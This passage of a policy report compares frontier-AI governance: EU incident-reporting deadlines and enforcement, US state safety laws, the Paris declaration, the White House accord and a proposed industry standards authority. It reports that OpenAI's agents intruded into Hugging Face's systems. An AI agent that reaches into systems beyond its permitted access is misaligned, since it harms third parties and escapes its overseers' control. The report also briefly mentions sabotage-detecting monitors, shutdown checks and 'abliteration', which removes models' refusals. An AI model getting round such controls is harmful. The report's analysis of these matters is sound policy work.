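The first report on a serious incident is due within a set time after the developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
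| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should ease the Frontier Model Forum's concern that companies share less when they fear a penalty.

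The Hugging Face breach shows how the timetable might work. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 19–20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by about 25 July. The company disclosed its role on 21 July, which suggests the deadline was achievable. But the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report much later and still be on time.

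The warning signs in May would probably have counted as near misses, situations that could have led to a serious incident but didn't. The Code has no separate deadline for reporting these. A developer may have to reassess its framework or update a Model Report after a near miss, but only if the near miss casts enough doubt on the existing safety case. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and in May OpenAI apparently did not see how serious the signs were.

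### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

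Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

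The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to such a request. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. In extreme cases, he said, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The known enforcement steps against frontier developers so far are requests and warnings. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year (Help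 Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A company ordered to stop using a system until it can prove compliance might lose more money than it would from a fine.

The AI Office also has ways to learn what a developer has left out. Employees and contractors can report problems anonymously. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain if they suspect its developer has broken the rules, so the hospital supplier in the earlier example could complain about a misleading safety certificate. The general complaints tool for the public does not cover the duties of model developers.

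It is less clear whether the regulator has enough people to examine everything it receives. In July 2025, the experts who wrote the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they praised UK AISI for its higher pay and faster recruitment. The AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Without enough specialists, the office might check that a Model Report has every required part but miss a badly designed biological test.

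### State laws in the United States

California was the first of the three states to act, when its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. California has since added two laws on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405.

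| Law | What developers publish | What they report to the state | What outsiders audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a transparency report for new models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; imminent danger to life within 24 hours | No required audit |
| California SB 813 | No compulsory publication | No compulsory reporting | Voluntary assessments by independent verification organisations |
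| California AB 1405 | No new safety report | No new incident report | No required audit of developers; a state registry sets standards for AI auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and transparency reports | Safety incidents within 72 hours; registration details | No required audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework, changes to it within 30 days, and transparency reports | Critical safety incidents, reportedly within 72 hours; registration details | An annual independent audit of large developers from 2028 |

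The laws place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which Illinois defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in these states, wherever the company is based.

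Only Illinois requires an audit. New York legislators passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent, have relevant experience and be given access to all necessary materials.

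The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the framework that the law requires it to write. The audit could show that a company skipped a promised test or released a model without the required approval. It would be less useful if the company had promised little. It may also encourage vague frameworks, because "we will conduct appropriate testing" is easier to satisfy than "we will run 100 attempts at each attack".

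SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent organisations assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, says these organisations will have to show appropriate expertise. AB 1405 adds standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together, the two laws could make it easier to find a competent assessor, including for the audits in Illinois. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part in the voluntary scheme.

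State regulators may also learn about problems from employees. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to give monthly updates to any employee who files a report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such provisions.

### Using one report in several places

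A developer could use the same threat models, test results and descriptions of safeguards for a Model Report in Europe and a transparency report in each of the three states. METR (2025) has drafted an example framework that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, which suggests that one document can cover much of what each requires. The regulators would all benefit if companies put the details in the same order and used the same terms.

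Some parts would still need to be separate. The European report covers harmful manipulation, whereas the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk centres on mass casualties and property damage. The AI Office gets an almost unredacted report, but the state laws rely more on publication, so companies also need a version that is safe to publish. Illinois also calls for machine-readable summaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

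An outside check that counts in one place may not count in another, because the Code requires evaluators to test the model, while Illinois requires an auditor to check the company's compliance. A team with wide access inside a company might do both jobs, but it would have to assess separately how dangerous the model is and whether the company did what it promised.

Incident reports are harder to combine because the deadlines and definitions differ. Suppose a developer learns on Monday morning that its model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach. If the breach meets every definition, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, to the EU by Saturday and to California within 15 days. The developer could prepare one factual account by Thursday and add the details that the EU requires. But California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers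 death, injury or a materially greater catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might be reportable in the EU but not in California.

A single framework also carries a legal risk for the developer. If it includes a promise made only to satisfy the European Code, an auditor in Illinois might check whether the company kept it. A cautious lawyer could therefore recommend separate documents, each committing the company to no more than the local law requires. Regulators could make a shared document more attractive by agreeing on a common core and letting companies mark where each commitment applies.

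## Voluntary agreements and a company-run standards body

Most leading AI developers are American, and Congress has not passed a law comparable to Europe's AI Act, so governments have also asked companies for voluntary promises. Governments and companies can agree on these in weeks, even in countries that have no AI law. But a regulator usually cannot fine a company for breaking one.

In the autumn of 2026, companies signed two voluntary agreements, one in Washington and one in Paris. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a standards body of their own.

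### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Some of them signed a declaration, which the Élysée published that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They single out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. An outsider could check only some of the declaration's promises, because the others are too vague.

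| Subject | What the signatories promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | To establish one, building on existing frameworks | Whether a document appears; it has no deadline and no named author |
| Publication | To publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | The findings for each new model, once someone has written the format |
| Shared repository | To create one that is open to the public | Whether it exists and which companies have added to it |
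| Disclosure | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | The system card, though not what the company left out of it |
| Outside evaluation | To support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little, because the company can decide what is appropriate |
| Shutdown | To have ways of stopping models within the developer's control, including in training and internal use | A demonstration in front of an auditor |
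| Early warning | To strengthen reporting and explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help | Almost nothing, because the text creates no duty to report |

The promise on shutdown is the most concrete. An auditor could ask a developer to start a harmless task on many machines and then stop it, and record how long the shutdown took and whether any copy kept running. But the declaration sets no time limit, and it covers only models the developer still controls. For downloaded models, the signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but promise nothing specific about it.

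The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Besides the qualifications in the table, it has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives evaluators only a few days could presumably continue to do so.

The repository could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. This would help smaller developers and standards committees, which often cannot see how the large companies run their tests. But the signatories have not settled who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish, and OpenAI's proposed disclosure list also leaves this unsettled.

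The declaration's signatories recognise the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", but they do not commit to sharing them. The phrase would probably cover the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, yet OpenAI could have kept quiet about them without breaking this part of the declaration.

The signatories' strictest-sounding commitment is to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. In Europe, this may add little to what companies must already do under the AI Act and the Code. In countries whose authorities have not set or recognised any such standards, it does not require companies to do anything.

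Governments also promised to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognised the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

### Who signed in Paris

The Dutch government's copy, dated 10 November, lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

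Other official copies differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day before, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The declaration is open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra states in the later list, but not why Sakana AI is missing from it. The Canadian copy also omits the word "verification", which the French and Dutch copies include among the urgent priorities.

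According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on either list. Without these companies, a common evaluation framework would not let a buyer compare, for example, a Google model with an OpenAI model on the same terms.

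CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. These criticisms seem fair, because the declaration sets no deadlines, names nobody to collect the findings, and states no consequence for a company that ignores it.

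### The White House accord

The American agreement came six weeks earlier, on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Donald Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both this accord and the Paris declaration.

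The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from getting into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026). It still marked a change for his administration, because David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Biden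 obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023, and that the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, contains many of the same principles.

At first the accord had no deadlines. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes. Reuters quotes the dates from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
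|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the Paris declaration. On 1 January, a journalist could ask each company for the name of its auditor. Some companies may have to make real changes before they can answer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably name the outside evaluators they had already taken on.

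It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If one company requires its monitors to catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts and another requires 50%, both could pass by meeting their own targets. The "minimum internal standards" due in January might fix this if all six companies adopted the same ones, but the published summary does not require that.

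Under the four steps, the auditor's report also goes to the board committee, and the steps don't mention publishing it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length. The public might therefore learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found. The Paris declaration is better on this point because its signatories promise to publish their non-sensitive findings.

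### The Call for Control and a UN-linked institution

Some governments want more than voluntary promises. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times (2026), 22 political leaders have endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

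The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore a new institution under the UN framework. It could write standards, make it possible to verify that developers follow them, and convene governments once a model passes an agreed level of capability.

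An institution like this would fill a gap. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold today, its developer may have to tell a regulator in Europe or in an American state, but nobody is responsible for calling other governments to a meeting. The Call does not create the institution or set any thresholds, and the thresholds would be hard to agree on. A model's score can change a great deal with the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. A government that wanted to avoid a meeting could argue for the harness that gave the lower score, so the institution would need an agreed test as well as an agreed threshold.

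It would also need access to the models. Without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, it could collect information and advise its members but would struggle to verify much.

Voluntary texts have continued to appear. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI, with executives from six large technology companies at the reception. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes them as industry-backed guidelines that are not meant to shape future regulation. Under one principle, developers and deployers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Nobody has defined "proportionate", so few companies would find this hard to accept.

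### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

All of these agreements leave someone else to write the detailed rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a body to write them. It would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class", and its developer would be encouraged to follow good practices such as publishing a system card and vetting important staff.

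At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He hoped it would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency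 that could block releases from the day it began work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The plan then lost its connection to the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, none of the companies appears to have announced a launch.

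A fuller account of the reporting comes from 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The authority would reportedly:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify auditors and audit firms.

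The third function would be valuable if the authority did it well. It could, for instance, turn "minimum internal standards" into a required detection rate for monitors, or define when outside evaluation is "appropriate". But under the White House accord, the six companies are supposed to hire auditors by 31 December, probably before the authority could certify any. Its work might also overlap with the INCITS framework and Appia's specifications, and a developer could choose whichever text suited it best.

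### How the authority would differ from FINRA

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and is funded by its members' fees. In these respects FINRA looks like a good model for a technical field where the experts work in industry, but its power comes largely from federal law and the SEC.

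| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal in July | Plan reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | The SEC supervises it | Federal oversight | None |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Who has to take part | By law, most firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody at first, later the developers of frontier models | Undecided |
| Power over a firm | Can fine or expel it | Later, a model would have to pass before release | Not reported |

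A brokerage firm that FINRA expels generally can no longer deal with the public. Expulsion from the new authority would be a much weaker threat, because an expelled developer could still release its model unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

Supervision also limits how far members can use the rules to serve their own interests. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, so it can refuse a rule that is too lenient or that mainly hurts small competitors. Under the September plan, nobody outside the authority would have that power. The companies can fairly reply that they wanted federal oversight and didn't get it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

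### Membership, testing and antitrust

The working group has not decided who can join. According to 李, the group does not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which people can download and modify, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would itself choose the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment.

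That choice could affect competition as much as safety. If the authority set the threshold just below the score of a rival's next model, the rival would have to hand over that model up to 30 days before release to a body its competitors founded. A month's delay is a serious disadvantage when leading models are replaced every few months, and it would hurt a small company most. If the authority set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could escape review.

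The group is also still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. The government's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has enough resources and want to add more tests. Extra tests would help if they covered risks that the government's tests miss. They would be less useful if companies began to offer the authority's results in place of government testing, because government institutes do not depend on the companies for money.

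Staffing could also create conflicts of interest. The people under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and some people may no longer be under consideration. Both candidates are well qualified, but the authority would eventually have to judge METR if it certifies evaluators, and OpenAI's models if it reviews models, so it would need strict recusal rules.

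Antitrust law may be the hardest problem. Crowell & Moring warn that the White House accord could raise antitrust concerns because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. The same concern would apply to the authority. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. American law generally tolerates competitors agreeing on a technical test more readily than competitors agreeing to produce less, so a shared jailbreak test should be fairly easy to defend. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis included in his proposal, would be much riskier for the companies unless Congress authorised it or a federal agency supervised it closely.

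### Objections from competitors and critics

Meta seems to have objected mainly to a regulator with government backing. 李 relays The Information's report that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, and that the idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. Stan attributes the failure to weak support inside the administration, but both explanations could be true.

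Zuckerberg accepts some outside checks. He signed the White House accord and called it "a significant positive step". The accord lets Meta choose its own auditor and write its own standards, whereas under the authority, three competitors would write standards that might later apply to Meta.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who should write them, who should have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere later signed the Paris declaration, which supports his claim that he does not oppose safety rules as such. Cohere also competes with the three companies, so it has its own reasons for wanting a say.

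Some people worry especially about open models. A developer that publishes its model for download cannot monitor users or switch the model off, so it could not meet a standard based on those safeguards. That might be the right result for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but for a weaker model it would only remove a competitor. An authority with no open-model developers among its members may not try hard to distinguish the two cases.

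Other critics doubt self-regulation itself, including Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, and Bill Gates, who said in September that it was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation mainly to answer public concern. The three companies already belong to the Forum, which has supported work on standards since before the authority was proposed. They would have to show that the authority could do something the Forum cannot, such as refusing to certify an auditor that one of them had hired.

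### How companies have kept earlier promises

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are the best test of voluntary agreements so far, because the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included ten of the original 16 companies. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also called on Mistral to publish a full framework. Mistral has since signed the Paris declaration.

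Most of the leading American developers published frameworks, but the quality varied. The institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators by averaging the opinions of seven outside reviewers. According to the index, even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
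|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The specific findings are more useful than the letter grades, which are opinions and depend on what the institute chose to measure. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which reveals little about how it tests its models. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.

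In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The institute's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, with some making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time. Everyone would also have to be able to verify the terms, and no existing agreement provides that verification.

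A company may still stop when it sees a danger. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, although no voluntary agreement required it to. But outsiders cannot base plans on a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

Developers also have a mixed record on giving outsiders access. Most of those that promised Britain early access in 2023 were reportedly slow to provide it, although government testers have since examined several important models. OpenAI offered embedded evaluators "employee-like access", but the access it has provided so far is narrower.

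The G7's Hiroshima AI Process relies on reporting instead. G7 members agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, later introduced a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply it. Every company answers the same questions and the answers are public, so readers can compare them. But the companies describe their own practices, so a detailed answer is better evidence of openness than of compliance. Hiroshima reporting is one of the institute's ten indicators of information sharing, the area where the three highest-ranked companies got their best or nearly their best grades.

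Companies have been more reliable about publishing documents than about accepting limits on what they build, and legal requirements may partly explain even the publishing. The institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing does not prove that the deadlines were the cause, since the companies' models were also becoming more dangerous, but it suggests that a government should put a date in a voluntary agreement and state the consequences of missing it.

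## Keeping requirements practical without weakening them

Companies often describe a weaker safety rule as more practical, and sometimes the old rule was impractical. A standards committee that ignores every complaint risks writing rules companies can't follow, so it needs a way to tell fair complaints from self-serving ones.

### What compliance costs

A developer that sells its model in Europe and the United States has to prepare similar evidence several times. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the EU Code, the American state laws and companies' voluntary commitments use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. If four authorities each wanted their own 20-day outside test of the same model, the few qualified evaluators would spend 80 working days on it.

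Public figures for the costs are rough. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts that a package covering many digital rules, not only those on AI, will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. eeNews Europe reports that simpler documentation for smaller companies is expected to save €225 million a year. Neither figure measures what a frontier developer spends on safety tests. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored models is more relevant, but it covers only one safeguard at one company.

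Test methods also go out of date quickly. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's first policy, of September 2023, required testers to use 1% of computing power for elicitation, keep a sixfold safety buffer and repeat the full assessment every three months. Anthropic replaced all three rules in October 2024 after finding that specific methods could become outdated and that the three-month schedule led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A formal standard that fixed those numbers in 2023 would probably have been out of date before publication.

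Keeping a sensitive report secret is also difficult, because each additional reader could leak it. Anthropic used to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised only that at least 200 employees will see them, partly because the company has grown.

Many costs are fixed, so they burden small companies most. Suppose a full assessment costs $2 million. That is 2% of annual training spending for a developer that spends $100 million, but half for a start-up that spends $4 million. Khan compares audits and evaluations before release to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they try to build a frontier model.

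Developers of open models mostly cannot monitor use or report incidents after release. A committee could exempt them from these duties or ask for stronger evidence before release, including tests of how easily someone can remove the safeguards. The second option takes more work, but an exemption would leave the risk unaddressed.

### A five-part test

This report proposes a test for whether a change simplifies a requirement. The test divides the requirement into five parts: what testers measure, the threshold, what the developer discloses, who checks, and what follows from failure. A change is a simplification if it removes repeated work and leaves all five parts intact, while a change to any part needs its own justification. The test does not come from any law, standard or company policy.

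The table applies this to an invented rule on jailbreaks.

| Part | The rule | A change that needs its own justification |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | 500 expert attacks on the system that customers will use | 50 attacks |
| Threshold | No more than 1% succeed | No more than 3% succeed |
| Disclosure | The regulator sees every attempt | The regulator sees a one-line result |
| Who checks | An evaluator with no other business with the developer | The developer's own staff |
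| Failure | No release until the developer fixes the problem | Release with a plan to fix it later |

Letting developers send the same report to three regulators would simplify the requirement without weakening it. Cutting the number of test attacks would make the requirement much easier to pass, even if the threshold stayed at 1%, because a system that should fail would be more likely to pass by luck. For example, a system that lets through 2% of attacks has about a 7% chance of passing a test with 500 attacks, but a 36% chance with 50 attacks, none of which may succeed.

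The test can only show which change people should debate. A second evaluation that looks like repeated work may still find an error the first team missed, particularly if it uses another method. A change that fails the test may also be a good idea, since the old rule may have been too strict.

### Reused evidence and similar models

Appia's plan to pass evidence from developers to their customers can simplify assessment. A hospital supplier can reuse the developer's jailbreak tests without losing information if it still tests its own tool on the hospital's notes. But if the hospital accepts the developer's certificate in place of that local test, the assessment measures the model inside the tool rather than the tool itself.

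It is harder to tell whether lighter treatment of a model similar to an earlier one keeps requirements practical or weakens them. Anthropic plans to analyse similar models together in its risk reports and justify each grouping, which mostly saves repetition. The EU Code goes further by exempting such models from outside evaluation, which leaves the checking to the developer.

A comparison can also miss a real difference. Suppose the earlier model completes 80 of 200 dangerous tasks and the new one completes 88. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. A developer could truthfully report no clear increase even if the new model were considerably more dangerous. A standard could reduce this risk by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that went through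 the full assessment, and to repeat the full assessment after a set time or number of releases.

### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. In the meantime, the Commission can still enforce the Act's separate duties for frontier model developers.

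Missing standards were one of the main causes of the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for it was to give companies the necessary standards before the rules took effect. But the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also attributes the delay to member states being late in setting up governance and conformity-assessment frameworks. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also mentions delays in naming national authorities. Even with finished standards, some companies might have had no authority or assessment body to deal with.

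Politics also contributed, so it would be unfair to blame the standards committees alone. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) presents the changes as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive by simplifying its rules.

The Commission first proposed linking the start date to the standards. According to the law firm CMS, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems 6 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available, and to embedded systems after 12 months. The dates in 2027 and 2028 were only the latest possible start dates. Under the agreement that Pinsent Masons describes, they became the actual start dates.

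If the standards had been ready in October 2026, the original proposal would have started the stand-alone rules in April 2027, eight months earlier than the final law does. But it would have given companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. The final law's fixed dates remove that incentive, but the rules may start before the standards exist.

Under the five-part test, the postponement is more than a simplification, because companies that do not meet the stand-alone rules face no penalty under them for 16 months. The justification is reasonable for duties that depend on a missing standard or assessor, but weaker for duties that companies could have met without either, such as keeping basic records.

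The same law contains a better example of simplification. The Commission may limit an AI Act duty that duplicates other EU product-safety law, if that other law protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. Another change weakens the requirement that companies ensure their staff know enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, which they could do by offering a course that teaches very little. Legislators justified this change by citing the burden on smaller companies, but it applies to large ones too.

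### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that commitment.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

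- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
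- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Developers face a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

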